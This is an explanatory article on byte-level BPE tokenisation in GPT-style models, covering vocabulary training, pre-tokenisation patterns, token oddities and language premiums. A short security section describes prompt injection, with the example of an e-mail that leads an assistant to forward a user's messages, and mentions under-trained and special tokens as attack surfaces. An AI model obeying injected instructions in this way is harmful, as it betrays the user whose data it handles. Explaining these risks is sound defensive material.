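# Byte-pair encoding tokenisation in GPT-style models: how the vocabulary is built and why it matters for security

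## What is a tokeniser, and where does it sit in a language model?

A tokeniser is a program that converts text into numbers for a language model (encoding) and converts the numbers the model produces back into text (decoding). GPT-style models, named after OpenAI's GPT series, need one because they only do arithmetic. Before the model runs, the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a sequence of bytes with its own number. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can read or write. Most GPT-style models get their vocabulary from byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair.

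Developers tend to overlook the tokeniser. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) complain that many teams reuse an existing one without asking whether it suits their languages or task. This habit can also be a problem for security, because all outside text, whoever wrote it, passes through the tokeniser to reach the model.

### One sentence, all the way through

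Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs an unfinished sentence through GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019: "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". The sentence has 37 characters. A computer stores it as 37 bytes, because a plain English letter, space or comma takes one byte each. The tokeniser turns those bytes into ten numbers:

14862, 318, 616, 25949, 11, 523, 616, 2802, 318, 607

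Every word here happens to be a single token, and the comma (11) is a token too. The space before a word usually belongs to the word's token, so 318 stands for " is" with its leading space. Both 318 and 616 occur twice because " is" and " my" occur twice. The model uses each number only to look up a row in a table, so the number's size has no meaning. Token 616 is numerically closer to 607 than to 14862, but that doesn't make it closer in meaning.

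That table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and 768 columns. Each row is a token's embedding, the list of learned numbers that represents it inside the model. Ten tokens become ten lists of 768 numbers. Nothing in row 607 records that " her" contains an h, an e and an r, so the model can only learn about spelling indirectly, from its training text.

The two copies of " my" fetch exactly the same row, so the model adds information about position to each list. The lists then go through a stack of identical processing blocks. As Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, describe it, each block has a step called attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, followed by a small neural network that transforms the result. (Their tool runs GPT-2 live in a web browser, and a reader can type in a sentence and watch this happen.)

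After the last block, the list at the tenth position, call it h, holds the material for predicting token eleven. The model compares h with a stored list uᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score zᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₅₀₂₅₇))

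In GPT-2 the lists uᵢ are the embeddings, according to Calvin University's demo, so the model uses the same table for input and output. A sampling step picks one token from the distribution. For Alice's family the sensible pick is " sister". The tokeniser looks up the bytes of that token and adds them to the text on the screen. The program appends the token's number to the other ten and runs the whole calculation again with eleven, repeating the process to produce a longer answer.

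### Characters and bytes

Most of the world's characters need more than one byte, although English letters need only one. A byte is eight binary digits and so has 256 possible values, which programmers write as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits. Unicode, the international standard for characters, assigns each character a number called a code point. Version 15.1 defines 149,813 characters. UTF-8, the usual rule for writing code points as bytes, uses between one and four bytes per character. Yergeau (2003) sets out the rule in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*.

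| Character | Code point | UTF-8 bytes | The same bytes in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | U+0041 | 41 | 01000001 |
| é | U+00E9 | C3 A9 | 11000011 10101001 |
| 😀 | U+1F600 | F0 9F 98 80 | 11110000 10011111 10011000 10000000 |

The first bits of the first byte show how many bytes the character takes. A leading 0 means one byte, 110 means two, 1110 three and 11110 four. Every later byte begins with 10. The remaining bits hold the code point. The code point for é is 233, or 11101001 in binary. A two-byte character has eleven bits for the code point, so padding with leading zeros gives 00011101001. The first five bits go into the first byte and the last six into the second, which makes the bytes C3 and A9 in hexadecimal.

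In UTF-8, each character has exactly one valid encoding, but many byte sequences do not encode any character. For example, the byte 128 (10000000 in binary) can only appear after the first byte of a character. Yergeau requires decoding programs to guard against invalid sequences and warns that careless handling may have security consequences.

A language model can produce byte sequences that are not valid text, because byte-level BPE can split a character's bytes between tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) encodes a Japanese birthday greeting of nine characters, or 27 bytes. The newest of the four vocabularies it compares uses eight tokens, with the first two bytes of the second character in one token and the third byte in the next. Neither token can be displayed correctly on its own. When a model outputs a stray fragment like this, the usual practice is to print a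 replacement character (�) in its place, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025).

### Why not whole words, or single bytes?

A tokeniser with a fixed list of whole words cannot cover all the new words, names, typing errors and computer code that people keep producing. It has to replace anything missing from the list with a single "unknown" token, so the model cannot tell one unknown word from another.

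A longer list helps a little but makes the model much larger. GPT-2's embedding table already holds 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, learned numbers. That is 31% of the 124.4 million in the version that Calvin University uses. With a vocabulary of a million words, the table alone would need 768 million numbers, about six times as many as the whole model has now. Karpathy and Turgutlu also note that each entry in a larger vocabulary appears less often in training, so the model learns less about it. This drawback matters later for security.

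A list of Unicode characters would be shorter than a list of words, but it would still have about 150,000 entries, and the standard keeps growing. Single bytes avoid both problems because there are only 256 possible values, so no text can contain an unknown one.

Using bytes as tokens makes sequences longer. The sentence about Alice would take 37 steps, compared with ten in GPT-2. In the attention step, each position draws on itself and every position before it, which makes n(n+1)/2 pairs for a sequence of n tokens. Ten tokens give 55 pairs and 37 bytes give 703, nearly thirteen times as many, and the gap widens as texts get longer. Longer sequences also use up more of the model's window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-2's window is 1,024 tokens, which would hold only a few paragraphs of English at one byte per token. According to the description of OpenAI's tokeniser library,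 *tiktoken*, a BPE token averages about four bytes in practice, so the same window can hold roughly 4,000 bytes.

A subword tokeniser gives each frequent word its own token, splits rarer words into several pieces, and falls back on single bytes in the worst case. In OpenAI's example, one of its recent vocabularies encodes "tiktoken is great!" as 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. These six tokens stand for "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", and together cover 18 bytes. Decoding the numbers gives back the original sentence.

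The split of "tiktoken" also shows that the pieces need not be meaningful parts of words. OpenAI notes that BPE will often split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing", which can help a model generalise because the same "ing" appears in many words. But "ikt" and "oken" are not meaningful parts of any English word. They are in the vocabulary because those letters often appeared together in the text OpenAI used to build it.

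A larger vocabulary can hold more whole words, and developers choose its size by trial and error. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and GPT-4's has a little over 100,000. The o200k_base vocabulary, which Docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0* lists for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series, has about 200,000.

### Two separate trainings

The tokeniser is separate from the language model. Developers train it first, on its own collection of text, and then freeze it, so it does not change as the model learns. This training only counts pairs and records which ones to join, without a neural network. Developers then typically run all of the model's training text through the tokeniser and store the resulting numbers. Karpathy and Turgutlu note that developers can discard the original text after that, since the model trains on the numbers alone.

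The vocabulary almost has to stay frozen because each embedding is tied to a row number. If a new tokeniser gave number 607, which stands for " her", to another piece of text, the model would apply everything it had learned about " her" to that text instead. Developers can add rows for new tokens at the end of the embedding table, but renumbering the old ones would ruin the model. This is one reason developers reuse a vocabulary in later models, as OpenAI did with o200k_base in GPT-4o and then GPT-5.

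The text used to build the tokeniser need not match the text used to train the model, and developers sometimes make them differ on purpose. Karpathy and Turgutlu give the example of including a lot of Japanese in the tokeniser's text. The vocabulary then gets more and longer Japanese tokens, so Japanese sentences become shorter sequences and more of them fit into the context window. A developer might want that even if Japanese is a small share of the model's training text. The vocabulary therefore reflects what was frequent in the tokeniser's text, even though the model learns its embeddings from different text.

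### Where the security questions come from

Three properties of this arrangement matter for security. The first is that many token sequences decode to the same text. Decoding looks up the bytes of each token and joins them, without checking how the sequence was produced. The canonical tokenisation of a text is the token sequence that the tokeniser produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is a non-canonical tokenisation. In the sentence about Alice, nine of the ten tokens are longer than one byte, and each of these can be independently replaced by single-byte tokens. These replacements alone give 2⁹, or 512, sequences that decode to the same sentence. OpenAI describes BPE as "reversible and lossless". This is true when text is encoded and then decoded, but decoding a token sequence and re-encoding the text may produce a different sequence.

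Some tokens get hardly any training. A string can enter the vocabulary because it is frequent in the text used to build the tokeniser, yet be almost absent from the text used to train the model. The token still has a row in the embedding table, and anyone can retrieve that row by typing the string, but the model has learned almost nothing about what the string means. Such under-trained tokens can make a model misbehave.

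Some tokens carry authority because they mark structure, such as the end of a document or the start of a user's message. These are called special tokens, and developers reserve them and add them by hand instead of producing them by merging. GPT-2's vocabulary consists of 256 single bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one special token, which separates documents. Chat models have more special tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same merges as o200k_base but a different table of special tokens, with 15 named and 1,075 reserved, according to the change log in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026).

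A chat template arranges messages and special tokens into the single sequence a chat model reads. In an OpenAI example with six short messages, GPT-4o receives 124 tokens, of which 21 are fixed markup from the template, with three for each message and three more to open the reply.

A chat model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, and perhaps a web page or e-mail to summarise, all in that one sequence. Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from someone with authority. For example, an e-mail might tell the assistant to forward the user's other messages, and the assistant might do it. Special tokens are the obvious way to mark who wrote each part of the sequence, provided that outsiders cannot produce them. Karpathy and Turgutlu regard the user's prompt as attacker-controlled text, in which a tokeniser should ideally not recognise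 any special tokens.

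## How does byte-level BPE build a vocabulary?

Byte-pair encoding began as a way of making files smaller. Gage (1994), in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, proposed finding the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file, replacing every occurrence with a byte value that the file does not use, and then doing the same again. Gage's worked example starts with nine characters and ends with four:

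ABABCABCD → XXCXCD → XYYD

X stands for AB and Y stands for XC, so Y expands to ABC. Most of the method's strength comes from this nesting. A run of 1,024 identical bytes shrinks to a single byte after ten replacements, because each one halves the length. The program stops when no pair is frequent enough to be worth replacing, or when it runs out of spare byte values. It then writes the table of replacements in front of the compressed data. Decompression needs only about 550 bytes of memory for that table and its working data, which made the method attractive for small machines. Gage admitted that compression was slow and that common alternatives often made files smaller.

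### From compression to translation

The method's second use was in machine translation. Neural translation systems of the time had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and looked up any others in a back-off dictionary. This worked badly for languages like German, which forms long compounds freely. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, examined 100 rare words from their German training text and found 56 compounds and 21 names. They wanted a system that could process words in parts, because a competent translator could work out most of the 100 that way.

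They changed Gage's method to merge characters instead of bytes. Each merge creates a new symbol, so the number of spare byte values no longer limits the number of merges. Merges cannot cross word boundaries, and each word ends with a special mark so that the program can restore the spaces after translation.

The bigger change was that Sennrich and colleagues kept the table rather than the compressed text. They built one table from a large body of text and used it to split any later text. Gage's program built a new table for each block of data and stored it in the compressed file, which added to the file's size.

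BPE improved translation quality only modestly. On English to German, combining eight models, it scored 24.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100, while the dictionary system scored 24.2. A cruder scheme, which kept the 50,000 most common words whole and cut the rest into pairs of letters, did best with 25.3. On rare words, BPE had an F1 score, which combines how many of a system's words were right with how many of the right words it produced, of 41.8%, against 36.8% for the dictionary system. On words that never occurred in the training text, the dictionary system did better, by 36.8% to 33.6%. BPE's advantage was its coverage from a compact vocabulary. The letter-pair scheme could not produce some of the words in the test.

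### From characters to bytes

This version of BPE still had no token for a character that was missing from the training text. Including all of Unicode in the starting vocabulary would take about 150,000 entries before the first merge. According to *GPT Tokenizer*, OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, popularised starting from the 256 byte values instead and building characters from them through merges.

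So GPT-2 went back to bytes, which Gage had used, but kept the unlimited supply of new symbols. A plain English letter is one byte and needs no merges, but a Japanese character usually starts as three bytes and needs two merges to become one token. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) shows that the character カ is a single token in an OpenAI vocabulary, while a four-byte emoji still takes three. Characters that were rare in the tokeniser's training text therefore take more tokens.

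GPT-2 also has no need for the end-of-word mark, because its tokens include the spaces.

### The training algorithm

Training needs a corpus (a body of text), a rule for cutting it into chunks, and a target number of merges. The steps are as follows.

1. Cut the corpus into word-like chunks, and list each distinct chunk w with the number of times it occurs, f(w).
2. Write each chunk as a sequence of bytes. Put all 256 byte values into the vocabulary as the first tokens.
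3. Count every pair of adjacent tokens (a, b) inside the chunks. If n(a, b, w) is the number of times the pair occurs in chunk w, its total is c(a, b) = Σ f(w) × n(a, b, w), summed over all chunks.
4. Pick the pair with the highest total. If several pairs tie, apply a fixed rule, such as taking the first one met.
5. Join the pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary. Record the merge rule, an instruction to join these two tokens whenever they are adjacent, along with its rank (first, second, third and so on).
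6. Replace every occurrence of the pair in the chunks with the new token.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the target number of merges is reached or no pairs are left.
8. Add any special tokens by hand.

Working on a list of distinct chunks saves a lot of time. If " the" occurs ten million times, the program examines it once and multiplies its pair counts by ten million. Sennrich and colleagues also avoid recounting everything in step 3 by updating only the totals that the last merge affected, as Gage's program already did.

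### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has only four distinct words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. We leave out spaces and treat each word as one chunk. The corpus has 79 letters of one byte each, so it starts as 79 tokens. The pairs "es" and "st" both occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The program reaches "es" first, so it merges that pair.

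| Merge | Pair totals before the merge | New token | Corpus length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e+s 9, s+t 9, w+e 8, l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+e 3, e+r 2 | es | 70 |
| 2 | es+t 9, l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+es 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+es 3, w+e 2, e+r 2 | est | 61 |
| 3 | l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+est 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+est 3, w+e 2, e+r 2 | lo | 54 |
| 4 | lo+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+est 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+est 3, w+e 2, e+r 2 | low | 47 |
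| 5 | n+e 6, e+w 6, w+est 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+est 3, low+e 2, e+r 2 | ne | 41 |
| 6 | ne+w 6, w+est 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+est 3, low+e 2, e+r 2 | new | 35 |
| 7 | new+est 6, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+est 3, low+e 2, e+r 2 | newest | 29 |

After seven merges the vocabulary has 263 tokens, including the 256 bytes. The words "low" and "newest" are single tokens, "lower" is low + e + r, and "widest" is w + i + d + est.

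Early merges affect which pairs are merged later. The pair w+e starts with a count of eight, ahead of l+o, but six of those eight come from "newest". Once the second e in "newest" has become part of "es", the count for w+e drops to two, and "we" never enters the vocabulary. The way ties are broken also affects the result. If the program had merged s+t first, the second merge would have joined e to "st", and the vocabulary would contain "st" instead of "es". The sample program that Sennrich and colleagues printed uses the same four words, but it also merges the end-of-word mark. Its third merge attaches the mark to "est", and the two vocabularies differ from then on.

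The winning totals are 9, 9, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6. They can never rise from one merge to the next, because a pair containing a new token can't occur more often than the pair that formed the token, and merging can only reduce the totals of other pairs. A token's rank is therefore a rough guide to how common its byte sequence was in the corpus. OpenAI's vocabulary files keep this order but omit the totals. According to Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, each line holds a token's bytes and its rank, and a lower rank means an earlier merge.

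Four of the seven new tokens no longer occur anywhere in the tokenised corpus. Every "es" is now inside "est" or "newest", every "lo" is inside "low", and every "ne" and "new" is inside "newest". These four tokens stay in the vocabulary because the algorithm never removes a token. The token "est" still occurs, but only in "widest". Five more merges (wi, wid, widest, lowe, lower) would turn each word into a single token, leaving eight of the twelve merged tokens unused.

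A real corpus has far more words, so most intermediate tokens are still used somewhere, but some are left over. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which occurred in their training text only as part of "safeguard". They found no such leftovers in their test text and noted that a program could undo the merge if one appeared. In a GPT-style model, a leftover like this can become an under-trained token.

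### Pre-tokenisation

Step 1 of the algorithm, pre-tokenisation, splits the text into chunks. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so the splitting rule determines which tokens are possible.

OpenAI stopped BPE from merging across different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation. *Understanding Byte Pair Encoding* shows why with two short texts. In "my dog. your dog.", the string " dog." occurs twice, so four merges turn it into a single token that includes the full stop. In "one dog. one dinosaur. one dingo.", the string "one d" occurs three times and becomes a token that spans a word and the first letter of the next. In a large corpus, this would happen constantly. The vocabulary would fill up with tokens such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", each with its own embedding, and the model would have to learn separately that they all concern dogs.

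The rule is a regular expression, a pattern written in a compact notation for matching text. GPT-2's expression is a list of alternative patterns, which the table below gives in order. Starting at the beginning of the text, the program tries them from top to bottom, splits off the chunk that the first matching pattern covers, and repeats from the end of that chunk.

| Piece of the pattern | What it matches |
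|---|---|
| `'s` `'t` `'re` `'ve` `'m` `'ll` `'d` | The ending of an English contraction, in lower case |
| ` ?\p{L}+` | One or more letters of any script, with the space before them if there is one |
| ` ?\p{N}+` | One or more digits or other number characters, with an optional space before them |
| ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` | One or more characters that are not letters, numbers or white space (mostly punctuation), with an optional space before them |
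| `\s+(?!\S)` | A run of white space, leaving off its last character if a visible character follows |
| `\s+` | Any white space that is left |

The optional space in the letter, number and punctuation pieces is the one exception to the rule against mixing categories. Without it, every space between two words would need its own token, and English text would take many more tokens. The fifth piece keeps the last space attached to the word when there are several. If a word has four spaces in front of it, the first three form their own chunk and the fourth stays with the word, so the word is tokenised as it would be after a single space.

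The pattern splits "She's owed 12500 dollars!" into six chunks: "She", "'s", " owed", " 12500", " dollars" and "!". BPE then merges only within each chunk.

OpenAI revised the splitting pattern for cl100k_base, the encoding for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. An encoding here means the pattern, merges and special tokens together. The old and new patterns, both in a copy of OpenAI's definitions file at Glama, split some kinds of text quite differently. In the table below, ␣ is a space and ⏎ is a line break.

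| Text | Chunks under the GPT-2 pattern | Chunks under the cl100k pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ␣12500 | ␣12500 | ␣ / 125 / 00 |
| SHE'S | SHE / ' / S | SHE / 'S |
| (dog | ( / dog | (dog |
| x:⏎␣␣␣␣return | x / : / ⏎␣␣␣ / ␣return | x / :⏎ / ␣␣␣ / ␣return |

Digits are now split into groups of at most three, and the space before a number is split off separately. Under the GPT-2 pattern, a number of any length is one chunk, so a common year or price can get its own token while nearby numbers do not. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that numbers such as 127, 677 and 804 split unevenly as a result. With a limit of three, there are only 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible chunks of ordinary digits, so a vocabulary can hold them all. Developers still disagree about the right limit, and Docs.rs lists a pattern for the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models that takes one digit at a time.

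GPT-2's pattern lists contraction endings only in lower case, so it splits "she's" and "SHE'S" in different places. The cl100k pattern ignores case in these endings, which is a small change.

Line breaks matter most for computer code. The GPT-2 pattern puts a line break in the same chunk as the next line's indentation, so the token containing the break can vary with how far that line is indented. The cl100k pattern ends the chunk at the break and includes any punctuation just before it, so a colon or semicolon at the end of a line can form one token with the break.

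The "(dog" row shows that cl100k partly relaxes the ban on mixing categories. A word can include one character before it that is not a letter, a digit or a line break, but punctuation after a word remains separate. Attaching the preceding character suits code, where names often follow a dot or a bracket, but it also means that "dog", " dog", "(dog" and ".dog" can again take up separate entries in the vocabulary.

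The o200k_base pattern ends a chunk where a lower-case letter is followed by a capital, so it splits the identifier "camelCase" into "camel" and "Case", while cl100k would leave it whole. It also keeps "She's" together as one chunk. In a comment in OpenAI's file, someone who did not design this encoding regrets some of the choices and adds that "you can allocate tokens more efficiently across languages".

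### How large are the vocabularies?

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of 256 single-byte tokens, 50,000 tokens created by merges, and 1 special token. OpenAI's later public encodings have vocabularies about two and four times as large.

| Encoding | Bytes and merged tokens | Special tokens | Total | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2, also called r50k_base | 50,256 | 1 | 50,257 | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
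| cl100k_base | 100,256 | 5 | 100,261 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| o200k_base | 199,998 | 2 | 200,000 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 series |
| o200k_harmony | 199,998 | 1,090 | 201,088 | gpt-oss |

Subtracting the 256 single-byte tokens leaves 100,000 merges for cl100k_base and 199,742 for o200k_base. The totals count only tokens that exist, so they are slightly smaller than the range of token numbers. In cl100k_base, the special tokens have non-consecutive numbers up to 100,276, which leaves 16 numbers unused. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms the total of 201,088 for o200k_harmony.

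Large vocabularies became practical because the rest of the model grew faster. The embedding table holds almost a third of the small GPT-2's learned numbers. The gpt-oss models store 2,880 numbers for each of 201,088 tokens, or about 579 million per table. They have separate tables for input and output, which together hold 1.16 billion numbers, about 1% of the larger model's 116.8 billion and 5.5% of the smaller one's 20.9 billion.

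OpenAI has not published an encoding for GPT-6, its main new model family of 2026. In late November 2026, the latest release of its tokeniser library was still *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), dated 17 August, before GPT-6 came out. Willison notes in *15 posts tagged "tokenization"* (2026) that OpenAI has not confirmed whether GPT-6 uses the same tokeniser as the GPT-5 family.

GPT-6 very probably uses the same vocabulary as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Willison cites an experiment by William Liu, who ran 31 test texts through seven models: GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and three versions of GPT-6. The total was 44,794 tokens for each model, and the counts matched on every text. Matching counts don't prove that the tokens are the same, but two different vocabularies would be very unlikely to match so exactly. When Anthropic changed its tokeniser for Claude Opus 4.7, Willison counted 7,335 tokens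 in a prompt that had been 5,039 tokens for the previous model. Docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.12.0* assigns the whole GPT-5 series to o200k_base, so GPT-6 most likely uses those merges too. Its special tokens could still be different, because ordinary test texts would not reveal them.

### What does BPE optimise?

Each BPE merge shortens the training corpus by the total number of times the pair occurs, unless the pair overlaps with itself, as in "aaa". Merging the most frequent pair therefore shortens the corpus more than any other single merge would. In the worked example, the totals for the seven merges add up to 50, and the corpus shrinks from 79 tokens to 29.

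BPE merges the most frequent pair at each step, but this does not always produce the best vocabulary. Suppose the corpus contains the chunk "wxyz" five times, "wx" three times, "xy" four times and "yz" three times, and there is room for two merges. BPE first merges xy, which occurs nine times. The most frequent pairs are then w+xy and xy+z, which occur five times each, so merging either one brings the total saving to 14 tokens. Merging wx and yz instead would save eight tokens each, or 16 in total. BPE does not reach this result because it selects each merge using only the current pair counts and never revises an earlier one.

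BPE chooses merges by frequency, regardless of meaning. The worked example finds the English ending "est" only because those three letters often appear together. "Er" is also an English ending and appears in "lower", but it occurs only twice, less often than any other candidate. Sennrich and colleagues hoped that their units would often match meaningful parts of words, but conceded that some splits were opaque. They found that their translation models worked well even when words were split into too many pieces.

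BPE also never checks whether a token will occur in the text the model is later trained on. Sennrich and colleagues had this problem when they built one shared vocabulary from both languages of a translation pair. Some pieces came only from the English side, so the system had never seen them in the other language, though they made up just 0.05% of the test tokens. They also left infrequent pieces out of the translation model's vocabulary because many were noise, such as characters from foreign alphabets. GPT-2 has no such filter and keeps all 50,000 of its merged tokens.

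## How is new text split into tokens, and what oddities result?

Encoding a new text involves no counting. The tokeniser applies the merge rules it already has, in order of rank, no matter how often a pair occurs in the new text:

1. Cut the text into chunks with the pre-tokenisation pattern.
2. Write each chunk as a sequence of single bytes.
3. Find every adjacent pair in the chunk that has a merge rule, and apply the rule with the lowest rank (the one learned earliest).
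4. Repeat step 3 until no adjacent pair has a rule.
5. Look up the number of each remaining token, and join the numbers from all the chunks in order.

A four-word corpus produced the merges es, est, lo, low, ne, new and newest, ranked one to seven. These merges can encode "lowest", even though the word did not occur in the corpus.

| Tokens so far | Pairs with a merge rule (rank) | Merge applied |
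|---|---|---|
| l o w e s t | e+s (1), l+o (3) | es |
| l o w es t | es+t (2), l+o (3) | est |
| l o w est | l+o (3) | lo |
| lo w est | lo+w (4) | low |
| low est | none | |

The result, low + est, happens to match English grammar. The split of "ones" into o + n + es does not. Both e+s (rank 1) and n+e (rank 5) could merge its e, and the tokeniser applies the rule with the lower rank number first. The vocabulary also allows o + ne + s, but the tokeniser never produces that split.

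The canonical tokenisation therefore depends on the ranks as well as the vocabulary, and it may not be the shortest. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) gives the example of "quantize", which the standard procedure splits into three tokens, qu + an + tize, although the vocabulary also contains "quant" and "ize", which would need only two.

### Small changes, different tokens

Merge rules match exact bytes, so a change that a reader hardly notices can alter the tokens. The same seven merges split "lowest" into two tokens but "Lowest" into four (L + o + w + est), because the rule for l+o does not apply to a capital L. The typo "lowset" also becomes four tokens (low + s + e + t).

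The same thing happens in large vocabularies. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "hello" (31373) and "Hello" (15496). It also has separate tokens for "one" (505) and " one" with a leading space (530), as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) shows. The model has to learn from its training text that the two tokens in each pair mean nearly the same thing.

Removing the last letter or two from a string can turn one token into several. Llama 3.2 encodes " processing" as one token but " processin" as two, " process" and "in" (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are you going to finish that?*). GPT-4's vocabulary has a single token for the programming name ".DefaultCellStyle", but Karpathy and Turgutlu show that the name becomes four tokens without its last two letters.

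Adding a digit to a number can change how the other digits are grouped. GPT-4's tokeniser splits numbers from the left into groups of at most three digits, so 296 stays whole but 1296 becomes 129 and 6.

### Arithmetic and spelling

This grouping is poorly suited to addition, which lines digits up from the right. In "1296 + 345", the token 129 stands for 129 tens but the token 345 stands for 345 ones, so digits with the same place value sit at different positions in their tokens. Writing the first number as 1,296 lines them up again, because the comma forces a split after the 1.

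GPT-2 splits numbers even less regularly because it sets no limit on the digits in a chunk. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that it may keep a four-digit number whole or split it after the first, second or third digit. Models still learn arithmetic, but they have more cases to learn. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, cite three studies that link single-digit tokens to better arithmetic than multi-digit tokens. Meta split all numbers into single digits for Llama 2.

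Spelling is also hard for models because a token's number and embedding do not list its letters. When asked how many times the letter l occurs in ".DefaultCellStyle", GPT-4 answered three instead of four. It also failed to reverse the string directly, but succeeded when told to first write out the characters with spaces between them, because each letter then had its own token.

The older open models tested in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), including Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, counted letters with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. By November 2025 the leading chat models could say how many r's are in "strawberry", a question chat models had become famous for getting wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failing on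 variations such as misspelled or made-up words, and presents signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question. Its examples are a few hand-picked conversations, so they give no error rate.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (learned numbers). One task was to count the letters in a word. Without a reasoning step, accuracy was 97.7% on English words that were a single token and 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Gemma 4 31B, for example, counted eleven letters in "undeclared", which has ten and splits into unde + cl + ared.

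Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which alone could make their letters harder to count. A better-controlled comparison matched English words with random strings of the same length. The random strings had 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English, so more of their letters were visible separately. Across all the tasks, only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Unfamiliar text should have been harder, so this suggests that the difference came from how the text was split into tokens.

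The larger models in that test can now do most simple character tasks. With four examples in the prompt, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or better in 25 of 32 results on word length, finding a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string. The best score for extracting the characters between two given positions in a text of a few hundred words was only 6.75%. Reasoning did not always help. With four examples, it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary software for tasks that require keeping count across a long string. They did not test the leading closed models, which may do considerably better.

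### Why some languages need more tokens

Text in non-Latin scripts starts at a disadvantage because it needs more bytes per character. In Land and Arnett's sample, a character took an average of 1.01 bytes in English, 1.81 in Russian, 2.51 in Hindi and 2.69 in Chinese.

The pre-tokenisation pattern can also increase the number of tokens a word takes. The cl100k pattern cuts Hindi words at vowel signs and other marks, which Unicode does not class as letters. When Land and Arnett trained tokenisers on the same multilingual text with different patterns, Hindi took 0.51 tokens per character with the cl100k pattern and 0.32 with the o200k pattern.

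Tokens per character is a poor measure for comparing languages, since one Chinese character can carry as much meaning as several English letters. Researchers therefore compare translations of the same text. The tokenisation premium of a language is

P = (tokens for the text in that language) / (tokens for the same text in English)

With the o200k_base vocabulary, *The African Language Tax* (2026) found premiums from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African language with its own script. The median premium across the 19 African languages was 1.88. None reached parity with English on any of the 11 tokenisers in the study.

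Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap for some languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The highest premium in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is 19, for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the older vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The script accounts for only part of this. Tamasheq, a Tuareg language, has a far lower premium in Latin letters than in its native Tifinagh script. Yet in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents, had the highest premium of any language on GPT-4o's tokeniser. The premium also depends on how much of the language was in the tokeniser's training text.

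According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a premium of 2 halves how much of the same content fits in the context window and doubles its price, since providers usually charge by the token. On o200k_base, English takes 1.22 tokens per word and N'Ko 10.87, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but fewer than 12,000 N'Ko words. Small differences in premium mean little, because the choice of translation affects the result. Two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokeniser.

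*The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reviews research showing that charging by the character would not remove the disparity. It also cites a finding that models are less accurate in African languages that need more tokens per word. The extra tokens may not cause the lower accuracy, since these languages probably also have less text for the model to learn from.

### Incomplete tokens and broken characters

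An incomplete token is one whose bytes do not form whole characters. Every byte-level vocabulary has at least 128 of them, because the byte values from 128 to 255 never represent a character on their own. Merging adds more, because a three-byte character takes two merges to build and the first produces only part of the character.

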